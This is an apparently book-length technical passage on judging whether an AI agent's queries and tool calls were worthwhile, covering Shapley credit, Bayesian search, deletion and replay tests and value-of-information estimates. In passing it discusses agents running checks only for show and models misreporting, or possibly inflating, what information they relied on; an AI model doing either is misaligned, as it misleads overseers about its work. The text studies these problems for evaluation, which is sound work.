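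Even the full Shapley value gives empty reads little credit if the judge calculates it after the fact. If value is measured as the chance of repairing the right file, each of the four empty reads gets about 0.013 in the run that found the fault in the fifth file, and the fifth read gets 0.82. In the run that ended with the unopened eighth file, each of the seven empty reads gets 0.125. The same empty read of the third file therefore gets about ten times as much credit in the second run as in the first.

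The Shapley value also doesn't show whether the agent should have made a query. If each backup check costs 2, a credit of 2.5 makes both look worthwhile, although the agent learned nothing from the second. With ten identical checks, the credit falls to 0.5 each, and even the first, which was sensible, looks like a waste. To judge the decisions, it is better to value the queries in the order the agent made them, so that the first check is worth 5 and every later one is worth nothing. Averaging over orders is useful for dividing a reward among contributors when nobody wants the result to depend on who came first.

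### Queries that are worth something only together

Taking queries in order also has a weakness. Suppose two hidden bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can take a sure 6 or guess whether the bits match, which yields 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without information, a guess is worth 5 on average, so the agent takes the 6. After seeing one bit, it still has an even chance of guessing correctly and still takes the 6, so either bit alone is worth 0. Seeing both bits tells it the answer and raises its payoff from 6 to 10, so the two together are worth 4.

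Chen and Waggoner use nearly the same example to define complements, pieces of information that become more valuable the more of the others one has. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a version with two people and four equally likely states. One person knows the state is 1 or 2, the other knows it is 1 or 3, and the question is whether it is either 1 or 4. Each considers the odds even, but if they pooled what they knew, they would be certain that the state is 1 and the answer is yes.

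A judge who measures the gain after each query gives the first bit 0 and the second bit 4. A judge who deletes one bit at a time gives 4 to each, for a total of 8, though the pair is worth only 4. The Shapley value divides the total correctly, giving 2 to each bit. Deleting one item at a time also overcounts in the run that ended with the eighth file. Deleting any one of the seven empty reads cuts the chance of a correct repair from 1 to 0.5, so the seven scores add up to 3.5, although the chance rose by only 0.875 over the whole search.

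A judge deciding whether reading the first bit was sensible has to consider the plan it belonged to. If reading each bit reduces the payoff by 1, reading both leaves a net gain of 2, but the agent has to start with a query that is worth nothing by itself. If the source of the second bit then goes offline, the agent takes the sure 6, and the first query has no effect on its choice. That query was still reasonable if the agent had good grounds to expect that the second bit would be available.

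A judge can't tell duplicates from complements by comparing texts, because the difference depends on the task. *When are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010) counts two signals as complements only if, in every possible decision, each makes the other more valuable, and as substitutes only if each makes the other less valuable. Chen and Waggoner define the terms for a particular decision, and they find that, trivial cases aside, no signals are substitutes for every decision. They also show that when someone chooses queries on a budget, efficient methods can secure at least 63% of the best achievable value if the signals are substitutes, but if they are complements, no method can guarantee any fraction of it without evaluating an exponential number of combinations.

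Complements are related to a more general result by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed in 1984 that, under fairly mild-looking conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing. The reason is the same kind of cutoff as in the backup example. So if information has any value, each added amount must be worth more than the last over some range. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists the consequences, including that people will not buy information in small quantities.

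Several weak pieces of evidence can together change a decision that none of them would change alone. Suppose the agent follows the size check on the backup with an equally weak check on the file's date, and the two checks make independent errors. If both raise an alarm, the chance of a broken backup rises to 10.6%, above the cutoff of 9.1%, and the agent holds off. The pair is worth only about 0.07, but either check alone is worth zero.

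Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, tested this effect with 156 students. Each student had to guess whether a jar was red or blue. The jar held 100 balls, 60 of its own colour and 40 of the other, and the students saw four draws free and could buy up to five more. A student who has seen three red balls and one blue puts the chance of a red jar at 9 in 13. One or two more draws can't overturn a guess of red, so buying fewer than three is pointless. A student who has seen two red balls and expects two more free draws has the same belief, but buying even one draw is useful because, together with the free ones, it could change the guess. The students behaved broadly as the theory predicts. When the draws so far favoured one colour, they bought more draws if they knew that free ones were still to come.

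Whitmeyer (2024) points out in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the Radner and Stiglitz result depends on what "a little information" means. If the agent can choose the most useful form for a given amount of information, even the smallest amount has positive value. For instance, a check that reveals the true state of the backup in 1% of runs and returns nothing in the rest provides very little information on average, but it is worth 1% of 5, or 0.05, on its own. Judges should therefore distinguish a query that can only return a hint from one that will probably return nothing but might settle the matter. Reading a single file while searching for a fault is a query of the second kind.

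### When an empty answer rules something out

An empty answer deserves credit only if it eliminated an alternative, which requires three things. First, the alternative must have been live, meaning that it had a real chance of being true and would have called for a different action. Second, the query must have been able to confirm it. Third, the search would probably have returned a result if the alternative were true, so that finding nothing is informative.

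Even a likely alternative isn't live if it would lead the agent to take the same action. If a fault in the third file and a fault in the fourth both call for restoring the same folder, the agent gains nothing by finding out which file is faulty. A log that records only when the backup job started can't show that the backup is corrupt, so finding no sign of corruption there is no evidence that the backup is intact.

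How much an empty result rules out follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability that the thing is in the place searched, and d the probability that the search would find it if it were there. After an empty search, the probability that it is there anyway is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

For one of the eight files, p starts at 12.5%. The table gives the result for searches ranging in quality from a full read to a quick scan for an error message that the fault may not produce.

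| Chance of finding the fault if it is there (d) | Chance that it is there after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 11.4% |

A search with a 10% chance of success hardly rules out anything. If d is zero, the formula returns p unchanged.

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how much can depend on d. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, carrying 228 people. Its two flight recorders had beacons that should have signalled under water, and ships listened for them for 31 days without success. After further failed searches, the French accident investigators asked a group of analysts to map where the wreck might be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they represented the possible locations by 75,000 points and applied Bayes' rule to each point after each failed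 search.

For the listening search, the analysts estimated that the sensors would pick up a working beacon within range 90% of the time. They capped this figure at 90% because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had proved too optimistic in the past. Each beacon had an estimated 80% chance of surviving a crash. The chance of detecting at least one beacon was 92% if they survived or failed independently, and 72% if they survived or failed together. The analysts gave the second case more weight and arrived at 77%. Hearing no beacon therefore reduced the probability that the wreck was in the area covered, but not to zero.

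Even 77% was too high. The analysts had enough doubts to draw a second map on the assumption that both beacons had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after one week, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. A beacon recovered from it gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a published comment, points out that searchers would never have found the aircraft if they had treated the area as already searched.

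Repeating a search helps little if every attempt shares the same defect. Suppose the two beacons survived or failed together. One pass over the wreck would then miss it with probability 0.28. If the misses were independent, a second pass would reduce this to about 0.08. But no number of passes can detect a dead beacon, so the probability falls only to about 0.21. Similarly, if an agent runs ten keyword searches in an index that lacks the relevant folder, the ten empty results look thorough but rule out very little.

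### Whether anything can be said to rule something out

One objection is that an agent could use this account to excuse any query. Even the agent that copied the company's mail archive could say that it had ruled out a warning in the mail.

The conditions exclude more cases than the objection assumes. An agent that copied the archive but never searched it had no chance of finding a warning, so d was zero and copying it ruled out no alternatives. Even if the agent searched the archive, the conditions require that the chance of a warning was large enough to matter.

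If only one of several alternatives can be true, their probabilities add up to at most 100%. When a fault is in only one file, at most twenty files can each have a 5% chance of containing it, so an agent can't justify reading a thousand files by claiming 5% for each. This limit doesn't apply to problems that can occur together, but an agent that claims a 5% chance of a problem for each of a thousand separate checks should find about fifty problems, and if it finds none, the claim was wrong.

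The order of a search also limits what an agent can later claim about its beliefs. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) examines which search orders a given set of beliefs can justify. Under Weitzman's rule, opening boxes in a particular order commits a searcher to reservation values that never rise from one box to the next. If an agent looking for a single object searched the mail archive before the backup log, it in effect claimed that the archive offered the better chance for the effort. It can't defend the search by saying that the archive was a remote possibility, checked for completeness. The constraint is loose when reservation values tie, as they do for the eight files, because every order is then optimal.

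These replies don't fully answer the objection. They all take p and d as given, but an agent, or a developer defending one, can choose both numbers afterwards to justify the queries already made. An example can simply assume eight equally likely files and a perfect read. In a real run, someone other than the agent has to estimate how likely the fault was to be in the third file and how likely the agent was to notice it there.

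## Testing whether the agent relied on what it read

A judge who doesn't know how likely an answer was can still use a deletion test to find out whether the agent relied on the answer it received. In the search through eight files, the judge could work out the result of the test from the description of the agent. Nobody can work out from a description what a language model will do when one of the forty pages it read is missing, so the judge has to run the model again without that page.

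### Removing an answer and replaying the run

The test has four steps:

1. Restore the run to the point just after the query, with everything before it as recorded.
2. Remove the answer from the agent's context, or put something else in its place.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, several times.
4. Replay the run the same number of times with the answer in place, and compare the two groups.

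A simple measure of the result is

reliance = share of replays with the answer that end in the original action − share of replays without it that do

The agent that tested the backup is replayed five times with the test result and five times without it. If it overwrites the database in all ten replays, its reliance on the result is 0. If it overwrites the database only in the five replays with the result, its reliance is 1.

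The first step, restoring the environment to an earlier state, is often the hardest. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test agents in an online retailer's simulated back office, which can be restored to any earlier state. Before changing anything, they confirm that every recorded observation comes back identical. Few real systems can be restored this way. A judge can't ask an agent to overwrite a live customer database ten more times, so the judge needs a copy of the environment.

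The agent may also repeat the query. If the result of the restore test is missing, it may run the test again, learn that the backup is sound and overwrite the database as before. The final action then shows no sign of reliance, even though the agent reran the test to recover the missing result. The judge should either make the source unavailable in the replays or count the repeated query as a difference.

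A judge can delete one answer at a time or several together. Deleting them one at a time is slow and misses duplicates, because the agent can still use the remaining copy. If an agent opened forty pages and quoted two, testing the other 38 separately at five replays each takes 190 replays, plus any for comparison. The judge could instead remove all 38 from the record just before the final action and replay only that step. If the agent still acts as it did, it probably relied on none of them at that point. This test can't show whether the pages influenced the search. If the group did matter, dividing credit among its pages again requires the Shapley value and the computation that comes with it.

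### Deleting an answer or replacing it

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares how the same agent performs when a tool returns a faithful answer, a misleading one or none. Removing the answer shows what it added to what the agent already had. Substituting a false answer shows whether the agent would still have followed the source if its answer had been different. The two tests can give different results, and agents that gained from a working tool sometimes did worse with a persistently misleading one than with no answers.

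An agent can rely on a source it doesn't need. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong tool results. The models adopted the wrong result in 68% of cases when it came from a web search, and they often abandoned correct answers they had given without tools. Deleting a correct search result might not change a model's answer, because the model already knew it, even though the model would have accepted a wrong result.

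A third option is a neutral substitute, which has the same form as the real answer but no relevant content. It controls for the effect of making a query at all. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about large images and can zoom in on a region. At each zoom, the researchers measured the model's lead, which is the probability it gave the correct option minus the probability it gave the most probable wrong one. They then replaced the enlarged region with another of the same shape from elsewhere in the image and measured the lead again.

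| Model | Rise in lead, real region | Rise in lead, irrelevant region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes kept 87% of the apparent benefit of zooming when it was shown an irrelevant part of the picture. A judge who had only compared the lead before and after each zoom would have concluded that the model relied on what it saw. For Qwen3-VL-8B, almost all of the benefit came from the content of the zoomed image.

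A substitute can also disturb the run in ways unrelated to the missing evidence. When Wang and colleagues replaced every region throughout a run, Mini-o3's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. Part of the drop came from repeated zooming. The model often detected that the picture didn't match its request and zoomed again, and 85% of its runs reached the limit on tool calls. Accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers forced a final answer at the limit, so the lost evidence probably mattered too. Deletion has similar but smaller side effects. Removing one document from a numbered list renumbers the rest, so *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) gives each document a fixed identifier.

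*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) also describes changes judges can make to other parts of a run, such as forcing a different action, editing the history or switching models partway through. For deciding whether information counts as used, the relevant change is to the answer the agent read, and the best design includes both a neutral substitute and a false one.

### Choosing what to compare

The final action is the most important thing to compare, but two replays can reach the same action by different routes. The judge can also compare the agent's next query or the number of steps it takes. Each comparison detects a different kind of use. An answer might not change the final action but still save the agent three searches, as the empty reads did in the hunt for the faulty file.

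Comparing the later steps of an original run and a replayed run one by one rarely works, because the runs soon diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option a web agent had chosen at its first step and let the agent continue. At each of the next three steps, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 22% to 28% of the time, and after one step the two runs were already on largely different pages. It is therefore fair to compare the next query or the outcome, but a later step in one run, such as the seventh, has no matching step in the other.

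The judge also has to decide when two actions are the same. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing actions by their meaning in context, since the same words can stand for different acts. In their example, "choice 2" means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. Two differently worded commands may also both overwrite the customer table, so a judge who compared only the text would mistake changes in wording for reliance in nearly every replay.

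*The Laws of Context Allocation* calculates how much less probable the agent's original text becomes when one document is missing, which requires no new replays. This can detect very small effects. But the probability may fall because the agent borrowed a phrase from the document, even if it would have made the same decision without the document.

### Differences that arise by chance

A language model often chooses each word partly at random, so two replays may differ even if nobody changed anything. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most probable word. Shah notes that models on shared servers still give varying results, because the order of the arithmetic depends on which other requests the server is processing. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text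 that follows may change too.

In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how consistent replays are on school mathematics questions by replacing single words in a model's solution, replaying the rest and estimating how much each word had affected the result. Two identical batches of replays disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates, mostly about whether a word had any effect. Feeding the recorded text back into the model, the usual way to replay a run, added more disagreement. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, at temperature zero, replays from recorded text disagreed with the reference on 40% of estimates, compared with 14% for an identical repeat from the model's saved internal state.

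These rates come from words where the model nearly chose something else, so they are higher than for a typical word, but an agent makes many such choices in a run. Matteson also found that the errors average out to about zero, so they have little effect on an average over thousands of items, but they do affect any list of the items that mattered. In Matteson's test, software that keeps the arithmetic in a fixed order removed the disagreement completely.

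Unstable runs are common. Canale and Soulis replayed 143 recorded runs five times each, repeating the agent's original action. They kept a failed run only if at most one of its five replays succeeded, and a successful run only if at least four did. Forty of the 143 didn't qualify. When they test a different action, they take its success rate and subtract the success rate of replays that repeat the original action at the same step. Because of this instability, the fourth step of the deletion test replays the run with the answer in place.

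*TRACER* (2026), a method for deciding how much of each tool's output an agent should keep, runs three pairs of replays and reduces the noise further by giving both versions in each pair the same random numbers. This helps less once the two texts have diverged. Shah also warns that even an irrelevant early step can seem to affect the outcome, because replaying from it redraws every later choice.

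With only a few replays, chance alone can look like reliance. Suppose the agent repeats its original action in five of five replays with the answer and two of five without it, so the measured reliance is 0.6. If three of the ten replays had departed from the original action at random, there would still be an 8% chance that all three were in the group without the answer. A judge who tests forty pages this way should expect a few false findings.

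### Pages that matter only for the next search

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) reports the largest deletion experiment on an agent's reading. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 questions sampled from HotpotQA, where most questions require facts from two articles. It could search Wikipedia up to four times per question and read up to ten new passages per search. For each passage the agent read, the researchers kept the recorded run up to that point, deleted the passage and replayed the rest. After dropping runs with only one turn, they had 23,322 observations.

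An agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills on global warming. Its first search returned a passage identifying Linda Lingle as the sixth governor. The passage didn't mention her party, so it wasn't enough to answer the question. But the agent used Lingle's name in its next query, which found the party. The final answer doesn't include her name, so a judge who looks only at that answer would count the first passage as unused.

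Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such passages bridge evidence. To count these passages, they gave every passage two scores. The first was how much a model's answer improved when the model saw that passage alone, compared with no passage. The second measured the effect of deleting the passage by combining three changes: the drop in the final answer's quality, the drop in the amount of relevant material the next query found, and the number of extra turns the agent took. They rescaled these changes, added them up and counted a passage as mattering to the run if the total was above the value for no change.

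| | Deletion made the run worse | Deletion did not |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a reader who saw it alone | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Did not help such a reader | 35.7% (bridge) | 61.0% |

The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the result is sound, a judge can't use a page's relevance to the question to tell whether the agent relied on it.

The researchers themselves raise serious caveats. Only 3.3% of passages helped the lone reader, and 36.85% had a deletion score above the threshold. If helping the lone reader and scoring above the threshold were unrelated, bridge evidence would make up 0.967 × 36.85%, or 35.6%, of the total. The observed 35.7% therefore adds nothing to the finding that the scores are unrelated. The lone reader was very weak, averaging 0.017 out of 1 with a passage and 0.012 without. When the researchers replaced it with a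 search engine's relevance scores, the bridge share was 27% and the correlation was again near zero, but they had to leave out 59% of the observations because their two relevance measures disagreed.

Chance variation is a greater concern. The researchers replayed each deletion once and ran no replays with the passage left in place. They ran the agent at temperature zero and expected the remaining noise not to change their overall conclusions. That is reasonable for an average, but the 36% is the share of passages that scored above a threshold. If no passage mattered, but 70% of replays came out differently by chance, half better and half worse, then 35% of passages would still appear to matter. The scores would also be unrelated to the passages' content, which would produce a correlation near zero.

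The published averages fit this possibility well. The combined score averaged 1.391, where 1.4 means no change, with a wide spread around the average. After a deletion, final answers and next queries were slightly better on average, though the agent took 0.13 more turns. Some passages may have helped the agent while others distracted it to a roughly equal degree, but nobody can distinguish this from noise without a control. Matteson found substantial noise with the same model, temperature and replay method, though on a different task.

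*Bridge Evidence* includes a second experiment, without replays, that checks which names in the passages appear in the agent's next query. Names concentrated in relevant passages appeared 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. This supports the explanation in the Lingle example, although the comparison does not appear to exclude names that were already in the question. The researchers also expected names from bridge passages to carry over more often, but found no clear evidence that they do.

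Bridge evidence therefore exists, but its share of what agents read is unknown. The 61% is also a poor estimate of unnecessary reading, because it includes duplicates and passages that confirmed what the agent already thought. A judge can conclude from the experiment that the next query belongs in the comparison.

### Asking the agent what it used

Asking the agent what it relied on would take much less computation than replaying its runs. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested how far models' answers to that question can be trusted. They gave models short factual questions along with outside information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a search result. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

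To test whether the answer depended on the information, the researchers asked the model the same question four more times without it. They labeled the information influential if the model had originally given the answer the information supported, but repeated that answer in at most one of the four replays. They labeled it non-influential if the model had originally given a different answer, or if it repeated the supported answer in at least three replays. Cases with exactly two matches received no label. If a model would give the supported answer half the time without the information, the case could fall into any category by chance, but such cases were rare. In a simulation that redrew the four replays, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same.

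Under this definition, information that confirms an answer is non-influential. If a user suggests Paris and the model would have said Paris anyway, its answer is independent support for the suggestion, and crediting the user would hide that. Zhou and colleagues note that "non-influential" means no measured change in the answer, and that the model may still have relied on the information internally. Their rule also treats information as non-influential if it moves the model to a third answer, neither its original one nor the one suggested, so it would miss a search result that led an agent to drop one suspect and name another.

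They scored the statements by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model credits influential information and how often it does not credit the rest. A model that always outputs "none" scores 0.50, as does one that guesses. On 1,708 questions with user suggestions, eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows five of these models and a small open model before and after training.

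| Model | Credited the suggestion when influential | Credited it when not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Zhou and colleagues measured which information had influenced each of a model's own replies, rewrote only the last line of the reply to match, and trained the model on the result. On a smaller set of 105 questions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached between 0.85 and 0.90. Some cases are easy, because a model that adopts a wrong suggestion has usually been influenced by it. But Qwen3-8B still improved from 0.49 to 0.77 on answers that all agreed with the suggestion, where agreement can't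 show which ones were influenced.

The training didn't always carry over from one kind of information to another. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited a search result in 94% of cases where the result influenced it, but also in 49% of cases where it didn't, for a score of 0.72. Training on four kinds of information, including search results, raised the score to 0.84. Training on user suggestions alone lowered it to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either suggestions or nothing. The researchers tested the commercial models only on suggestions and notes in the system prompt, so it is unknown how well those models report on search results.

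An agent's written reasoning is another kind of self-report, and *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tested it by changing the reasoning instead of the information. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first step in an agent's reasoning, let the agent continue, and compared the final answers. They stayed essentially the same for 92% of general knowledge questions, 96% of science questions, and 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the agent had to start by denying that humans are changing the climate, and it still reached its usual conclusion.

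Khanzadeh concludes that the agent doesn't rely on much of the reasoning it writes. But the agent may have noticed the planted error and corrected it, which Khanzadeh also reports, and an agent that corrects a mistake isn't necessarily ignoring its own argument. The size of the study is also unclear. Khanzadeh mentions 500 questions but describes an audit of 30 pieces of reasoning, and 30 cases divided among three subjects can't produce the three reported percentages. The result supports little more than a warning against treating a sentence such as "the backup works, so I will proceed" as proof of reliance.

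An agent's own account of what it relied on is currently weak evidence, especially when it denies relying on anything. Claude Opus 5.5 said it had relied on a suggestion in 10% of the cases where it had and 2% of those where it had not, so such a statement multiplied the odds of reliance by about five. When it said "none", the odds fell by only 8%. For the trained Qwen3-8B, "none" reduced the odds by almost two thirds. However, these statements had no consequences for the models in the experiments, and an agent that loses reward for unused information would have a reason to claim that it used everything. Zhou and colleagues recommend such statements as a supplement to replaying the model without the information, and a judge could use them to choose which answers to test first.

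### Answers that confirm the plan

Even when a judge runs it carefully, the deletion test measures only the effect of the answer the agent received. A reassuring result from the backup check therefore tends to score zero, because the agent would have overwritten the database anyway. Its value in hindsight was also zero.

The score also depends on the agent's habits. If its instructions forbid overwriting without a successful restore test, the agent will stop when the test result is removed, and the same reassuring answer will score 1. A zero may mean that the answer confirmed the plan, that another answer gave the same information, or that the agent ignored an answer it should have acted on.

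In their study of image models, Wang and colleagues say that a model is "calling without looking" if its lead was above 0.95 before it first zoomed in, or if no region it saw raised the lead by at least 0.01 more than an irrelevant one would have. On one set of questions, between 35% and 73% of runs met this definition, depending on the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 64% of zooms came when the lead was already above 0.95, and those zooms had almost no effect on average. Such a model may be zooming in out of habit, or it may just as well be confirming an answer it is nearly sure of. The score can't distinguish the two, because a region that agrees with a confident model's answer barely changes the lead.

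A judge can test whether the agent relied on a check by replaying the run with a false result. If the judge replaces "the backup is sound" with "the backup is broken" and the agent holds off on overwriting the database in every replay, it was paying attention to the result. If it overwrites the database anyway, it ran the check for show. This test works better than deleting the result when a query could have changed the plan but didn't. However, the agent that copied the company's mail archive would also pass if it read the messages, since a planted warning about the backup would presumably stop it too. The replay shows that the agent would have responded to such a message, but not whether it had any real chance of finding one.

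## Estimating what a query could have changed

Replaying a run with a planted answer doesn't show how likely the agent was to get that answer, and nobody records such probabilities, or the payoffs, for a real agent. A language model works from a running text, and its beliefs and priorities are at best implicit in what it writes and does, so the judge has to infer them, usually after the run has ended.

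### One log entry, worked through

A judge can estimate the value beforehand of a recorded query in five steps:

1. Hide the answer and everything that came after it.
2. List the actions open to the agent at that moment, including other queries.
3. List the plausible answers, with a probability for each.
4. For each answer, ask what a competent agent would do next.
5. Average the payoffs over the answers, and subtract the payoff of the best action without the query.

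Suppose the judge applies this to an invented entry from the run of the agent that plans to overwrite the customer database:

> Step 14. Last night's backup exists, but nobody has tested it. Query: open the backup program's status file. Answer: (hidden)

The agent can overwrite the database without testing the backup, which as before earns 10 if the backup is sound and loses 100 if it is broken. It can hold off, which earns 0. Or it can run the perfect restore test, which subtracts 2 from the payoff, and overwrite only if the backup passes. If one backup in twenty is broken, testing first is the best choice for an agent that hasn't seen the status file. Its expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5, compared with 4.5 for overwriting without a test.

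The status file might record a clean finish, warnings or a failure. The judge assumes that it records a clean finish for 90% of sound backups and warnings for the other 10%. For broken backups, the judge assumes a clean finish in 20% of cases, warnings in 30% and a failure in 50%.

| Answer | Probability | Chance backup is broken | Best next step | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean finish | 86.5% | 1.2% | Overwrite untested | 7.55 |
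| Warnings | 11% | 13.6% | Restore test | 0.73 |
| Failure | 2.5% | 100% | Hold off | 0 |

The last column adds up to 8.28, so the query is worth 8.28 − 7.5 = 0.78. Almost all of this comes from the clean finish, which brings the chance of a broken backup below 2%, the point at which the restore test is no longer worth running. A clean finish is the least remarkable answer, but it is the most likely to change the agent's next step. The agent usually overwrites the database either way.

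The result depends on assumptions that the judge may not be able to defend, and the table below varies two of them. Where half of the broken backups finish cleanly, 30% still produce warnings and the other 20% record a failure.

| Share of backups that are broken | Share of broken backups that finish cleanly | Best step without the query | Value of the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Restore test | 0.78 |
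| 5% | 50% | Restore test | 0.02 |
| 1% | 20% | Overwrite untested | 0.60 |
| 1% | 50% | Overwrite untested | 0.30 |
| 20% | 20% | Restore test | 0.20 |

If opening the file costs 0.1, the query is worth making in four of the five cases. The exception shows that the judge needs to know what share of broken backups finish cleanly. At a failure rate of 5%, a clean finish no longer justifies skipping the restore test once that share exceeds about 35%. The company's records of past backups might settle this. If they don't, the judge should give a range of values instead of a single one.

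Leaving an option off the list of actions can distort the result even more. A judge who forgot about the restore test would value the status file at 3.05, nearly four times too high, because the file would look like the agent's only protection against a broken backup.

Payoffs may be just as uncertain as probabilities. For cases where nobody can state them, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes repeating the calculation over a class of payoff functions and looking at the worst case. If one source does at least as well as another for every function, it is the more informative source. This can rank a full restore test above a partial one, but it can't show whether either is worth running.

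### Proving that an answer could not matter

A judge can sometimes dismiss a query without numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. The diagram has a node for each relevant fact, one for the agent's decision and one for its payoff. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent sees the fact before choosing.

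In their example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The school an applicant attended affects the quality of their education, which affects their grades. The example assumes that gender affects neither. The model could therefore benefit from knowing an applicant's school but not their gender.

The general test asks whether an observation X is nonrequisite, which means that

X ⟂ U | (the agent's other observations, its decision)

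where U is the payoff that the decision can influence. The symbol ⟂ means that the items on the right block every path between X and U in the diagram. Knowing W blocks a path that runs through W as a link in a chain (X → W → U) or as a common cause (X ← W → U). A path through a common effect (X → W ← U) carries no information unless the agent knows W or one of its consequences.

A nonrequisite observation has no value, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the test finds every observation that the diagram alone can show to be worthless. An observation that passes would be valuable under some probabilities and payoffs, but not necessarily the real ones. The company's mail archive passes because a message could mention a broken backup, but the diagram can't show that the chance of this is one in a million.

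The test can also miss redundant queries. After a perfect restore test, the status file adds no information. But the state of the backup affects both the file and the payoff, and the diagram's arrows don't show that the restore test is never wrong, so the file still passes. A run also contains many decisions, so the judge would have to fix in advance how the agent will act later, and someone has to draw the diagram. That effort makes most sense for a routine task, where one diagram can be used for thousands of runs.

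### Simulating the answers

A language model can supply the missing probabilities. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for agents deciding whether to ask their user a question. The model first assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user would answer in each case, then gives new probabilities assuming each answer. The method uses these to compute the question's expected gain and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. The agent asks the best question if the result is positive. A judge could apply the same procedure to the history of a finished run.

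Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping online. In 18 of 20 conditions, it matched or beat simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model is confident, even though the researchers had tuned those rules for each task. The two exceptions came from a game that mixed animals and diseases, where the method led by 1.36 points at a moderate penalty per question but fell behind at the two highest penalties. At the highest, the method scored −0.96 while an agent that asked nothing scored 0, which suggests that the method overestimated the value of its questions. The models' stated probabilities were also less accurate for diseases, where a correct answer earned ten times as much.

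*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to requests with no fixed list of meanings. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model propose a handful of interpretations, simulate the user's reply under each, and score the action that would follow. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' hidden preferences when given examples of other users' preferences, and about 50% without them. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

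They also compared REVOIR with a version that chose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, when the assistant's answer ended the conversation, the two gave answers of similar quality, but the information-gain version asked more questions. Choosing by information gain can favor queries like the size check on the backup, which reduces uncertainty without affecting the decision.

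Both methods look only one query ahead, so in the example of the two hidden bits they would assign the first bit a value of zero. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is short-sighted. The experiments measure how well the agents did overall, so they are only indirect evidence that the estimated value of any one query was right.

### Learning from past runs

With enough recorded runs, a developer can train a program to predict which queries will help. Liu, Song and colleagues did this in *ToolGate* (2026) for models that answer questions about images using tools such as text recognition and object detection. They defined the value of a call as the chance of a correct final answer if the agent makes the call, minus the chance if it skips the call. Since a run shows only one of these outcomes, they approximated the value by making the model give its best answer just before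 and just after each call.

Of 15,782 calls by Qwen3-VL-30B, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% did the reverse, and 78.3% left the answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to recognise calls that had corrected an answer in a run that ended well. The model's inputs are the history and the proposed call, but not the call's result.

When this model could block calls, the agent made 1.00 calls per question instead of 2.73 and used 64% as many tokens, the units of text that determine its running cost. Accuracy hardly changed (71.2% compared with 70.8%), even though the model was trained on other sets of questions. When the agent was asked to judge for itself whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%.

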